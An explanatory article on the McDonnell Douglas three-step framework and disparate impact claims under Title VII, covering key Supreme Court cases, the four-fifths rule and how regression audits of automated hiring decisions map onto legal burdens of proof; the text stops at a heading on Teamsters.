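# Proving discrimination in three steps: the McDonnell Douglas framework and its translation into regression tests for automated decisions

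## Two kinds of discrimination claim, two kinds of burden, and what a regression reports

The McDonnell Douglas framework is a method of proof for discrimination cases in the United States, named after McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Applicants who believe that an employer rejected them because of their race or sex seldom have direct evidence, such as a confession or a memo, so the framework lets them prove their case indirectly in three steps. First, the applicant makes an initial showing that the employer must answer. Second, the employer states a legitimate reason for the rejection. Third, the applicant tries to prove that this reason is a pretext, meaning that it is not the real reason and covers a discriminatory one. *Major Issues in the Federal Law of Employment Discrimination* (Rutherglen, 2012), a guide for federal judges, describes this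 as the standard analysis of individual claims of intentional discrimination.

Auditors of automated decisions, such as the scores that software assigns to job or loan applicants, follow a similar sequence using regression, a statistical method that compares groups while holding other factors constant. They measure the gap between groups, hold the stated reasons constant and examine the gap that remains. The legal and statistical sequences match at some points and differ at others. US law recognises two kinds of discrimination claim, each with its own three steps, a distinction that technical writers often miss.

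### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against discrimination at work. It applies to employers with fifteen or more employees and protects five attributes: race, color, religion, sex and national origin. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the statute, provides the amended text in *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*. The statute contains two prohibitions for employers. The first forbids refusing to hire, firing or otherwise discriminating against a person because of a protected attribute. The second forbids sorting workers or applicants in ways that tend to deprive people of opportunities because of such an attribute.

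Lawyers distinguish two claims under these provisions. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, in which an employer treats someone worse because of a protected attribute. Under a 1991 amendment, a plaintiff can win by proving that the attribute was one motivating factor among others. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than others and the employer cannot adequately justify it, whatever the intent.

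The same facts can lead to either claim, as they did at the Duke Power Company's Dan River plant in North Carolina. Until 1965 the company employed Black workers only in its Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the other four departments. On July 2, 1965, the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring anyone it hired into a department other than Labor to have satisfactory scores on two aptitude tests, in addition to a high school diploma. Thirteen of the plant's fourteen Black employees sued.

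The workers could argue that managers who had openly kept Black workers out until that summer then chose requirements they expected Black applicants to fail. That is a disparate treatment claim, and it depends on the managers' intent. The timing looks suspicious, but the lower courts found no discriminatory purpose, and the company was paying two thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school. The workers could also base a claim on the requirements' effects, regardless of motive. In North Carolina in 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had completed high school. In a separate EEOC case, 58% of white test-takers and 6% of Black test-takers had passed a battery that included the same two tests. The company had never studied whether either requirement predicted performance, and white employees without diplomas were doing the jobs well.

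In Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971), the decision that created the disparate impact claim, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the workers because of the tests' effects. It did not overturn the finding that the employer had no discriminatory purpose, but wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" tests that hold back minority groups and are unrelated to ability on the job.

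The choice between the claims therefore changes what counts as a defence. If the managers had picked the tests to exclude Black workers, they could not have defended themselves with evidence that the tests predicted performance, because Title VII bars business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination. They picked the tests innocently, but good faith is not a defence to a disparate-impact claim. The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the point in Connecticut v. Teal (1982), where an employer argued that its overall results for Black workers made up for one test's effect. The Court answered that the employer was confusing unlawful discrimination with discriminatory intent.

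### Who has to convince whom

In a civil case, the judge or jury decides whether a disputed fact is more likely true than not, which is a far lower standard than the criminal one. Two different duties govern how the parties try to prove or dispute that fact.

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the judge or jury that a point is more likely true than not. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with this burden loses. The burden of production is only the duty to offer evidence on a point, whether or not it convinces anyone. Suppose a manager testifies that she turned down an applicant because he had no welding certificate. Her testimony satisfies a burden of production even if the jury later decides that she was lying. Under a burden of persuasion, the employer would have to convince the jury that her account is more likely true than not.

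The two kinds of claim differ mostly in which of these burdens the employer carries. Under McDonnell Douglas, the employer carries only a burden of production, and the plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. In disparate impact cases, the 1991 amendment requires the employer to "demonstrate" its justification, which the statute defines as meeting both burdens.

Many cases never reach a jury. Before trial, either side (usually the employer) can move for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case on the written evidence. The judge grants the motion if no reasonable jury could find for the other side, even reading the evidence in that side's favour. The burdens matter most at this stage, because a plaintiff who carries the burden of persuasion has to show enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find discrimination. Rutherglen found that practice varied widely between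 the federal appeals courts. Some judges held that questions of intent should rarely be taken from a jury, while others granted summary judgment more freely.

### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

Under Griggs, workers first show that a practice disproportionately excludes one group, and the employer must then justify it. The Supreme Court added a third step in Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody (1975), where it remarked that workers could still win by pointing to another selection method that would serve the employer with less racial effect. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Court reduced the employer's burden in the second step to producing evidence of a justification, without having to prove it. Congress reversed that change in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and wrote all three steps into Title VII.

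At step one the plaintiff must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity, and showing an imbalanced workforce is not enough. In Wards Cove, the unskilled jobs in two Alaskan salmon canneries went mostly to minority workers and the better-paid skilled jobs mostly to white workers. The Court held that, instead of comparing the two groups of jobs, the plaintiffs needed to compare the minority share of the skilled jobs with the minority share of the labor market for those jobs. Congress kept that part of the ruling. It also allowed plaintiffs to challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they can show that its elements "are not capable of separation for analysis". This exception is relevant to anyone challenging a score built from hundreds of inputs.

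At step two the employer must prove that the practice relates to the particular job and is "consistent with business necessity". How hard this is to prove remains unsettled. In Griggs the Court called business necessity the touchstone, but its next sentence mentioned only a relationship to job performance, which is easier to show. Congress put both phrases into the statute and, as Rutherglen observes, did not resolve the ambiguity.

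If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win at step three by proving that an alternative practice would serve the employer's purpose with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Few plaintiffs win this way. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue that prediction models ought to change this. They argue that for most prediction problems, developers can build many models that are about equally accurate but select different people, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists, and a developer can find it far more easily than a rejected applicant can. They would make the search part of the employer's burden at step two, and they cite a federal appeals court that took that view before Albemarle. The statute is a serious obstacle to this proposal. Rutherglen reads the 1991 amendment as explicitly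 requiring the plaintiff to prove the alternative, and as overriding agency guidelines that had placed that burden on the employer.

| | McDonnell Douglas (disparate treatment) | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Must the plaintiff prove intent? | Yes | No |
| Step 1, plaintiff | Evidence that a qualified person lost out in circumstances that call for an explanation | Proof that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups |
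| Step 2, employer | A legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason (production only) | Proof that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity (production and persuasion) |
| Step 3, plaintiff | Proof that the reason is a pretext for discrimination | Proof of a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt |

Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, found that work on algorithmic fairness tends to equate disparate treatment with feeding a protected attribute into a model, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. But unequal outcomes only satisfy step one of a disparate impact claim. Disparate treatment depends on whether a person acted with discriminatory intent, and an algorithm has no intent of its own, as Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal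 Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*. A manager who chose a model because she knew it would screen out Black applicants would be liable for disparate treatment, even if the model never received anyone's race.

The Supreme Court encouraged this confusion in Albemarle when it described a less discriminatory alternative as evidence of "pretext", the same word it used for the last step of McDonnell Douglas. Rutherglen traces this to an unresolved question about whether disparate impact exists to catch hidden intent that plaintiffs cannot quite prove, or more broadly to remove unnecessary barriers whether or not anyone intended them. Courts have never fully settled the question, but the statute requires no proof of motive at any step, which fits the broader reading better.

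### The four-fifths rule of thumb

Many engineers would say that a disparity is large enough for step one if it fails an 80% threshold. That threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies issued in 1978 to settle their differences over employment tests. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants, the ratio is 74%, which is below the threshold.

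Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, explain why the four-fifths rule has never been a legal test. The agencies wanted a practical way to decide which employers to investigate, and they disclaimed its use for resolving individual complaints. The Guidelines also do not bind courts because the EEOC, by its own account, can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. In 1988 the Supreme Court called the ratio no more than a rule of thumb, and appeals courts have followed. A ratio under 80% can support a plaintiff's case but does not guarantee it, and an employer with a ratio over 80% can still be liable. The rule itself may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the Guidelines had gone to the White House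 for review, part of a wider federal retreat from disparate impact.

The statistical objection to the four-fifths rule is that it measures the size of a gap in selection rates without accounting for how easily chance could have produced it. Raghavan and Kim illustrate this with two hypothetical firms. Both hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, a ratio of 67%, so both fail the rule. One firm hired 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, while the other hired 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have shown adverse impact against men.

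The four-fifths rule can also give odd results when hiring rates are very low or very high. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails, with a ratio of 75%. An employer that hires 90% and 73% passes, with a ratio of 81%, although its 17-point gap keeps a far larger share of Black applicants from being hired than the first employer's half-point gap.

Courts have mostly turned to tests of statistical significance instead, and some also ask whether the gap is big enough to matter in practice. They disagree on that second requirement. Tobia (2017), in *Disparate Statistics*, contrasts an appeals court that accepted a difference of one percentage point with another that dismissed 4.5 points as trivial. He argues that no real disparity is too small for step one, but warns that courts may disagree less than they seem to, because some judges use "practical significance"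 to mean the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

The ratio has nonetheless found a new use in software. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how researchers gave the name "disparate impact" to a metric based on the 80% ratio and then built that metric into fairness toolkits. Even Chien and colleagues, who criticise this practice, credit Griggs with endorsing the rule, although the agencies issued the Guidelines seven years after Griggs and the opinion contains no such ratio. Raghavan and Kim warn that a developer can tune a model until it passes and so head off a lawsuit at step one, without asking why the groups score differently.

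### Reading a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as whether a firm hired an applicant, varies with several factors at once. A control variable is a factor that the analyst holds constant to compare otherwise similar people. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) mentions geography, job type, performance, education and seniority as typical controls in employment cases. For each factor, the regression produces a coefficient, which measures how much the outcome changes with that factor while the others stay fixed.

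Take the larger of the two firms. With no controls, a simple linear regression of hiring on sex gives women a coefficient of minus 0.10, which is the ten-point difference between 30% and 20%. This is the raw gap. Now suppose that the job calls for a certificate, that 60 of the men and 20 of the women hold one, and that hiring went like this:

| | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| With certificate | 24 of 60 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
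| Without certificate | 6 of 40 (15%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All applicants | 30 of 100 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Men and women did equally well among certificate holders, and also among those without a certificate. Controlling for the certificate therefore reduces the coefficient on sex to zero. The coefficient that remains after controlling for the stated reasons is the adjusted gap. If equal numbers of men and women had held certificates, the control could not have explained the difference, and an adjusted gap would have remained.

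An adjusted gap of zero is good evidence against disparate treatment, since the firm seems to have applied its certificate rule evenly. But it does not rule out disparate impact, because the plaintiff may be challenging the certificate rule itself. At Duke Power, controlling for diplomas and test scores could have removed much of the racial gap from an analyst's estimate, even though the Supreme Court found those requirements unlawful.

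Because hiring is a yes-or-no outcome, analysts usually prefer logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43, and a 20% chance is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. With p for the probability of being hired, the equation is

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × certificate

where "woman" and "certificate" equal 1 for applicants who fit the description and 0 for the rest. The coefficient b₁ is on a logarithmic scale that few people can read directly, so analysts convert it into an odds ratio by raising the constant e, about 2.718, to the power b₁. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Without the certificate in the equation the firm's odds ratio is 0.25 divided by 0.43, or 0.58, and with it the odds ratio is 1.

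An odds ratio can differ widely from a ratio of selection rates, so readers who confuse the two can make serious mistakes. For the employer that hires 2% of one group and 1.5% of the other, both measures are about 0.75. For the employer that hires 90% and 73%, the ratio of rates is 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the odds ratio is 0.30.

Every coefficient comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from sample to sample by chance. For the ten-point raw gap, it is about six points at the firm with 100 applicants of each sex and about 19 points at the firm with 10. A common rule calls a coefficient statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. That corresponds to the 5% level, meaning that if sex made no difference, a gap that large would appear in no more than one sample in twenty. The ten-point gap is not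 significant at either firm. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size in roughly one sample in ten at the larger firm and in more than half of samples at the smaller one. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same percentages, the gap would be more than five times its standard error, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. With enough data, even a trivial gap becomes significant.

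Statistical significance does not show what caused a gap. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, note that the most common statistical tests sometimes suggest discrimination where there is none. A larger sample does not fix an unfair comparison. The 5% level also does not correspond to the civil standard of proof. The one-in-ten figure for the larger firm is the chance of seeing such a gap if sex played no part. It does not mean that discrimination is 90% likely, or that it is unlikely. A jury weighs all the evidence, so it could find discrimination more likely than not even when the coefficient is not significant at the 5% level, if a supervisor's emails also suggested discrimination. It could also reject a claim supported by a significant coefficient.

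## The three steps of McDonnell Douglas as courts apply them

### Percy Green's application

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and laboratory technician, worked for McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer in St. Louis, from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. Green, a long-time civil rights activist, blamed the layoff on his race. That October he and other protesters stalled their cars on the main roads to the plant at the morning shift change, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. The next July a group that he chaired picketed a downtown building where the company had offices, and someone chained the front door shut. Green first testified that he had approved of the chain, and later that he had not known about it beforehand.

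About three weeks after the picket, McDonnell Douglas advertised for mechanics. Green applied, and the company rejected him because of the two protests. He sued, claiming that the company had turned him down because of his race and in retaliation for his civil rights work, both of which Title VII forbids. The trial judge dismissed the race claim because the EEOC had made no finding on it, and denied Green's requests for statistics that might have supported it. The judge also ruled against Green on retaliation, holding that Title VII does not protect illegal protests. The federal appeals court revived the race claim, but its three judges wrote five opinions that disagreed about what each side had to prove.

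The U.S. Supreme Court took the case to settle that question, and its unanimous 1973 opinion set out the three steps and applied them to Green. He met the first step because McDonnell Douglas kept looking for mechanics after rejecting him and did not dispute that he was qualified. The company answered by pointing to the stalled cars. The Court wrote that Title VII does not oblige an employer to rehire someone who has deliberately broken the law to disrupt its business. But it sent the case back so Green could try to prove the company was using the protest as a cover for a decision based on race.

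After a second trial, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled against Green in Percy H. Green v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation (1975). The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed in a 1976 decision of the same name. The company had hired seven people for the same kind of job on the day it rejected Green. One of them was Black and started on a higher salary than the six white hires. Green had easily cleared step one but failed at step three, as many plaintiffs have since.

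### Step one: the plaintiff's first showing

The first showing is called the prima facie case. In the 1973 version, which fits a rejected job applicant, the plaintiff proves that

1. he belongs to a racial minority;
2. he applied for a job that the employer was trying to fill, and was qualified for it;
3. the employer rejected him despite his qualifications;
4. the job then stayed open, and the employer kept looking for people with his qualifications.

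In Texas Dept. of Community Affairs v. Burdine (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that these elements rule out the most common innocent reasons for a rejection, chiefly that the applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. Employers seldom reject qualified people for no reason, so an unexplained rejection looks suspicious, and the law presumes it was discriminatory. If the plaintiff proves the four elements and the employer offers no explanation, the judge must rule for the plaintiff. The presumption's purpose is to make the employer, who knows why it acted, give its reason, and it does not rest on any estimate of how often unexplained rejections are discriminatory.

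Because an employer can answer so easily, the U.S. Supreme Court has kept the first burden light and describes it as "not onerous". St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993) gives an example in which 40% of a company's workers belong to a minority group that makes up 10% of the local labor market. A member of the group with the minimum qualifications applies for a job, a hiring officer from the same group rejects him, and the search continues. The company seems to favor the group, if anything, yet the applicant has a prima facie case and the company must give a reason for rejecting him.

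The example also shows that a plaintiff needs no statistical disparity at step one. Title VII protects individuals, so an employer that hires many Black workers can still be liable for rejecting one applicant because he is Black. The Supreme Court held in Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters (1978) that a racially balanced workforce does not shield an employer from such a claim. In Green's case, the Court cautioned that even a disparity may not settle why an employer rejected one person, particularly if the employer had a good reason. An auditor, by contrast, begins by measuring a gap between groups.

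The elements vary with the type of employment decision. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that Melvin Hicks, a shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, met them by proving that he was Black, that he was qualified for the post, that his managers had demoted and later fired him, and that a white man eventually filled the position. In a layoff there may be no replacement, so the plaintiff usually points to someone whom the employer kept. Burdine could point to a man who had worked under her. In age cases, the replacement can also belong to the protected group. In O'Connor v. Consolidated Coin Caterers Corp. (1996), a company had replaced a 56-year-old with a 40-year-old, who was also old enough for the age discrimination statute to protect. The Supreme Court held that courts should look at the difference between their ages.

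For decades some appeals courts asked more of plaintiffs from majority groups. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who had worked for the Ohio Department of Youth Services since 2004, applied for a management job there in 2019. The agency chose a lesbian woman. Days after Ames's interview, her supervisors removed her from her post as program administrator, and she accepted a demotion with a large pay cut. A gay man got her old post. The Sixth Circuit acknowledged that her prima facie case would otherwise have been easy to make, but it required a majority plaintiff to show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. Typical evidence would have been proof that a gay person made the decisions, or statistics showing a pattern of such discrimination. Four other appeals courts had adopted or suggested a similar rule.

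In Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement for majority-group plaintiffs at step one. Title VII protects "any individual", and the Court had held in 1976 that white employees can sue on the same terms as Black employees. The Court also objected that the rule required one specific kind of evidence from every majority-group plaintiff, although the elements of step one are supposed to vary with the facts. The ruling concerned only step one, so Ames still had to answer the agency's other defences in the lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the opinion but questioned whether judges should use the framework at summary judgment.

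### Step two: the employer states a reason

Burdine worked for a Texas job-training program funded by the federal Department of Labor, which threatened to close it for inefficiency. To save the program, the state agency agreed to reorganise the staff. The agency's director fired three people, including Burdine, and kept one man as the program's only professional employee. The director testified that the three had not worked well together. The appeals court held that this was not enough, and that the agency had to prove its reason by a preponderance of the evidence and show with objective evidence that the man it kept was better qualified than Burdine.

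The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on both points. An employer at step two has only a burden of production, but it must present its reason through admissible evidence, such as a manager's testimony. A lawyer's argument or the employer's written answer to the complaint is not enough. The reason must be clear and reasonably specific, so that the plaintiff knows what to attack, and it must justify a ruling for the employer if true. The judge does not consider at this stage whether the witness is believable.

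The appeals court in Green's case gave "subjective" reasons little weight, but the Supreme Court rejected that view. In Chapman v. AI Transport (2000), the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia accepted subjective reasons as long as the employer gives a factual basis for them. Under Chapman, it is not enough for a manager to testify only that she did not like an applicant's appearance. She has to give specifics, such as that his hair was uncombed and he had dandruff on his shoulders.

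The reason also need not be wise or closely related to the job. Burdine leaves employers free to choose between equally qualified candidates on any lawful ground. In Raytheon Co. v. Hernandez (2003), a disability case, a company refused to rehire a former employee who had resigned after failing a drug test, citing its policy against rehiring anyone who had left for misconduct. The Supreme Court held that such a neutral policy satisfies step two, and that the appeals court was wrong to ask whether the policy screened out recovering addicts, because that is a disparate impact question. An employer can therefore satisfy step two of a treatment claim through a manager's testimony about a rule, but fail step two of an impact claim because it cannot prove that the same rule is necessary.

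The appeals court in Burdine worried that employers would invent reasons, and the Supreme Court gave three answers. The employer has to be specific, which gives the plaintiff something to disprove. It has an incentive to back up its reason, since the jury may otherwise disbelieve it. And the plaintiff can obtain documents from the employer and from the EEOC's investigation before trial. The second answer fits what happened in Green's second trial, six years before Burdine, when the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri found that McDonnell Douglas had proved its reason by a preponderance of the evidence, which was more than step two required. The third answer gives a plaintiff little help if the employer wrote little down.

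### Step three: proving pretext

Once the employer has stated a reason, the plaintiff must prove that it is a pretext for discrimination. Under Burdine she can do this directly, with evidence that bias was the more likely motive, or indirectly, by discrediting the employer's explanation. Most plaintiffs combine several kinds of evidence.

A **comparator** is a person outside the plaintiff's group, similar in the relevant respects, whose treatment a court can compare with the plaintiff's. In McDonald v. Santa Fe Trail Transportation Co. (1976), for example, which held that Title VII protects white workers too, a trucking company accused two white workers and one Black worker of stealing the same shipment of antifreeze, and fired only the white workers. If theft was the reason, the company should have fired all three.

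Green's comparators were white employees who had blocked traffic to the plant during strikes in 1965, 1967 and 1972. Police arrested several of them, but the company did not fire them. The Eighth Circuit rejected the comparison for several reasons. The company had treated black and white strikers alike. It had granted the strikers an amnesty to get them back to work, whereas Green was no longer an employee and had nothing to bargain with. The company had also refused to take back Bruce McCarthy, a white worker whose firing set off the 1967 strike, because of his illegal conduct after his dismissal, and an arbitrator had upheld that decision.

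Appeals courts differ in how strictly they judge which differences between two people matter. The Seventh Circuit took a flexible view in Coleman v. Donahoe (2012). The Postal Service had fired a Black woman who told her psychiatrist that she had thoughts of killing her supervisor, but had only briefly suspended two white men who threatened a co-worker with a knife. The court accepted the men as comparators although they had a different immediate supervisor, because the same manager had decided all three cases. The Eleventh Circuit is stricter. In Lewis v. City of Union City (2019), it required comparators to be similar "in all material respects" and placed the comparison at step one. A plaintiff there who relies on comparators can therefore lose before the employer has given any reason, which makes the first step considerably harder than it appears in Burdine. In a small workplace, there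 may be nobody who matches closely enough.

Plaintiffs who lost a promotion can also compare their qualifications with those of the person who got it. Some courts used to demand a gap so large that it would "jump off the page and slap you in the face". In Ash v. Tyson Foods, Inc. (2006), a case about two Black workers at a poultry plant who lost promotions to white men, the Supreme Court rejected that phrase as unhelpful but declined to say how large the gap must be.

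**Shifting explanations.** An employer's real reason for a decision should not change between the rejection letter, the EEOC investigation and the trial. In EEOC v. Sears Roebuck & Co. (2001), the Fourth Circuit held that giving different justifications at different times for not hiring an applicant was in itself evidence of pretext. An employer can, however, add detail without changing its reason. A manager who first writes "not a good fit" and later describes a poor interview may be telling the truth both times.

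**Departures from policy.** An employer may skip the warnings its handbook promises, or hire someone who lacks a qualification it listed as essential. The Supreme Court recognised departures from normal procedure as evidence of intent in Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977), a constitutional case about zoning, and judges apply the same reasoning to employers. The evidence is much stronger if the employer followed its procedure for other people, because a manager who ignores the handbook for everybody may only be careless.

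The plaintiff can show that the employer's account of the facts is false. Roger Reeves was 57 and had worked at Sanderson Plumbing Products for forty years when the company fired him in 1995, saying he had kept inaccurate attendance records for the workers he supervised. At trial, Reeves offered evidence that the records were accurate. The automatic time clock often failed to read workers' cards, so he checked who was at their stations and wrote in the times himself.

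The 1973 opinion allowed plaintiffs to use statistics on the employer's workforce as supporting evidence. Green showed that nonwhite workers never made up more than 6.4% of the company's workforce between 1960 and 1965, in a metropolitan area that was 14% nonwhite. The Eighth Circuit gave more weight to recent hiring, which was 11% nonwhite in 1965 and 22% in 1966. The 1966 figure is weak evidence of the company's motive for rejecting Green in July 1965, because by 1966 the company was facing his complaint.

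### The honest belief answer

An employer whose facts turn out to be wrong often replies that it believed them at the time. Most appeals courts accept this answer, because disparate treatment depends on intent. A manager who fires an innocent worker for theft, sincerely thinking him guilty, has made a mistake but has not fired him because of his race. The U.S. Supreme Court partly supported this view in Burdine, writing that an employer is not liable merely for misjudging applicants' qualifications, although a court may treat the misjudgment as evidence of pretext.

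Courts differ on how good the employer's grounds must be. In Kariotis v. Navistar International Transportation Corp. (1997), Navistar had fired a worker on disability leave after investigators filmed her moving about, and she said she had been unfit to work. The Seventh Circuit asked only whether the managers honestly believed she was cheating, and ruled for the company. The Sixth Circuit set a stricter test in Smith v. Chrysler Corp. (1998), which requires an employer to show that it reasonably relied on particular facts it had when it made the decision. Under either test, a plaintiff can respond by showing that the decision-maker knew the truth or ignored evidence that anyone who cared about the truth would have checked.

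The Sixth Circuit's version seems safer, because a careless investigation is easy to stage and sincerity is hard to disprove. Neither version deals well with a sincere belief that comes from bias. A supervisor who assumes that older workers are careless may honestly conclude from thin evidence that an older worker's records are wrong, when he would not have concluded this about a younger worker. The plaintiff then needs evidence of how the supervisor formed his opinion, because proving the opinion mistaken will not be enough.

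### When the jury does not believe the employer

The Supreme Court has answered whether a plaintiff wins by discrediting the stated reason in two cases, beginning with *Hicks*. In 1984, new managers took over the halfway house where Hicks worked. His record had been satisfactory, but within weeks they suspended, reprimanded and demoted him. They then fired him for threatening his supervisor during an argument. The trial judge, sitting without a jury, found that the reasons they gave were not the real ones. He found that Hicks was the only supervisor they punished for his subordinates' violations, that they overlooked worse conduct by his colleagues, and that his supervisor had manufactured the final argument to provoke him.

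The judge nevertheless ruled for the employer. He found that a crusade to get rid of Hicks had existed, but that Hicks had not proved it "was racially, rather than personally, motivated." Two Black people had sat on the board that recommended disciplining him, the managers had not punished the Black subordinates who committed the violations, and the number of Black employees had stayed the same. The appeals court reversed, holding that a plaintiff who disproves every reason the employer gave is entitled to win.

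The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the trial judge on the rule, by five votes to four. Once the employer has produced evidence of a reason, the presumption from step one disappears, and the only remaining question is whether the plaintiff has proved intentional discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that Title VII imposes liability for discrimination, and that finding the employer's explanation unbelievable is different and much less than finding discrimination. He added that a company usually has to rely on an employee's account of his own state of mind, so a company whose witness the jury disbelieves has not necessarily lied. The judge or jury may still infer discrimination from that disbelief and the prima facie case, without further evidence.

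Justice David Souter's dissent made two strong objections. Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence, so they win mainly by refuting the reasons the employer gives. Under the majority's rule, they must also anticipate reasons the employer never gave but a judge might find in the record. This had happened to Hicks, whose employer had not offered personal hostility as its reason. Souter also noted that an employer with no innocent explanation is better off inventing one than staying silent, because silence at step two loses the case. Scalia conceded this but thought it unremarkable, since a defendant who ignores a lawsuit also loses, while one who files a deceitful answer gets a hearing. The majority's reading fits the statute better, but Souter was right about the burden it puts on plaintiffs. Hicks lost again when the case went back.

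Parts of the majority opinion suggested that a plaintiff needed something more than a disproved reason. Several appeals courts began to require it, an approach lawyers called "pretext-plus", until Reeves's case ended the practice. His jury had found for him and awarded $35,000 in compensation, plus another $35,000 because the violation was willful. The Fifth Circuit threw out the verdict. It accepted that the jury could have disbelieved the company about the attendance records, but held that Reeves had not shown that his age was the real reason he was fired.

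In Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc. (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Fifth Circuit and held that a prima facie case, together with enough evidence to disbelieve the employer's explanation, may be sufficient for a verdict of discrimination. Jurors may infer from a false explanation that the employer is covering something up, as they may with any other party who lies about an important fact. The employer also knows best why it acted, so if its explanation fails, discrimination may well be the most likely one left. Reeves had further evidence, because Powe Chesnut, the manager behind his dismissal, had told him that he was "too damn old" to do his job. The Fifth Circuit had discounted such remarks because Chesnut did not make them while deciding to fire him.

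The Eleventh Circuit and other appeals courts regularly quote two limits on this rule. An employer still wins without a trial if the record conclusively shows some other nondiscriminatory reason for its decision. It also wins if the plaintiff has raised only a weak doubt about the stated reason and there is abundant, undisputed evidence that no discrimination occurred. Judges have some room in applying these limits. In a First Circuit case decided after Reeves, a Puerto Rican manager whose employer had promoted him several times and then dismissed him lost at summary judgment because the court did not think a rational jury could find national-origin discrimination from his evidence.

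| Employer at step two | What the judge or jury finds | Who wins |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no evidence of a reason | The facts of the prima facie case are true | Plaintiff |
| Gives a reason | The reason is the real one, and the protected attribute played no part | Employer |
| Gives a reason | The reason is false, and covers discrimination | Plaintiff |
| Gives a reason | The reason is false, but the real motive was something else, or remains unclear | Employer |

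### Mixed motives and bias passed on by a supervisor

Proof of pretext works best when a decision had one real reason, but a manager can act on both a lawful and an unlawful reason. The motivating-factor rule, which the 1991 amendment added to Title VII, makes the employer liable in such cases even if its stated reason was true. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and reinstatement, but a court can still issue a declaration against it and order it to pay the plaintiff's legal fees. In Desert Palace, Inc. v. Costa (2003), a Las Vegas casino had fired the only woman in its warehouse after a physical altercation with a male co-worker, whom it merely suspended. The casino argued that she could use the rule only if she had direct evidence of bias, but the Supreme Court unanimously held that circumstantial evidence is enough. The rule does not extend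 to some other statutes, such as the one on age discrimination. Since Gross v. FBL Financial Services, Inc. (2009), a worker in Reeves's position has had to prove that the company would not have fired him but for his age.

The person who signs the dismissal may also be unbiased but rely on someone who is biased. Staub, a hospital technician and Army reservist, had two supervisors who resented his military duties. One placed a disciplinary warning in his file, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The head of human resources, who had no hostility toward his service, reviewed the file and fired him. Staub sued under a statute that protects members of the armed forces and, like Title VII, uses a motivating-factor test. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of bias, intending to cause a dismissal or similar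 action, and the act is a proximate cause of that result, meaning that the link is not too remote. The decision-maker's own investigation does not automatically protect the employer. If the investigation relies on the supervisor's biased report without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from that report, the employer remains liable. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire.

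## How group statistics prove intentional discrimination in court

In 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court let Percy Green use statistics on McDonnell Douglas's workforce to prove pretext because they might help show whether his rejection "conformed to a general pattern of discrimination against blacks". If a company regularly turns away qualified Black mechanics, its stated reason for turning away one of them becomes harder to believe. But the Court warned that such a pattern may not settle an individual case.

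The opinion did not explain what counts as a pattern or how to measure one. The Court took up those questions in pattern-or-practice cases, which are lawsuits about whole workforces. The plaintiff in such a case claims that intentional discrimination was the employer's regular procedure, and relies largely on statistics to prove it. Because this is a disparate treatment claim, the plaintiff has to prove intent. According to *Class Claims of Disparate Treatment*, a legal commentary, a group's underrepresentation usually has to be greater to support an inference of intent than to support a disparate impact claim.

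### Teamsters: from a pattern to a presumption

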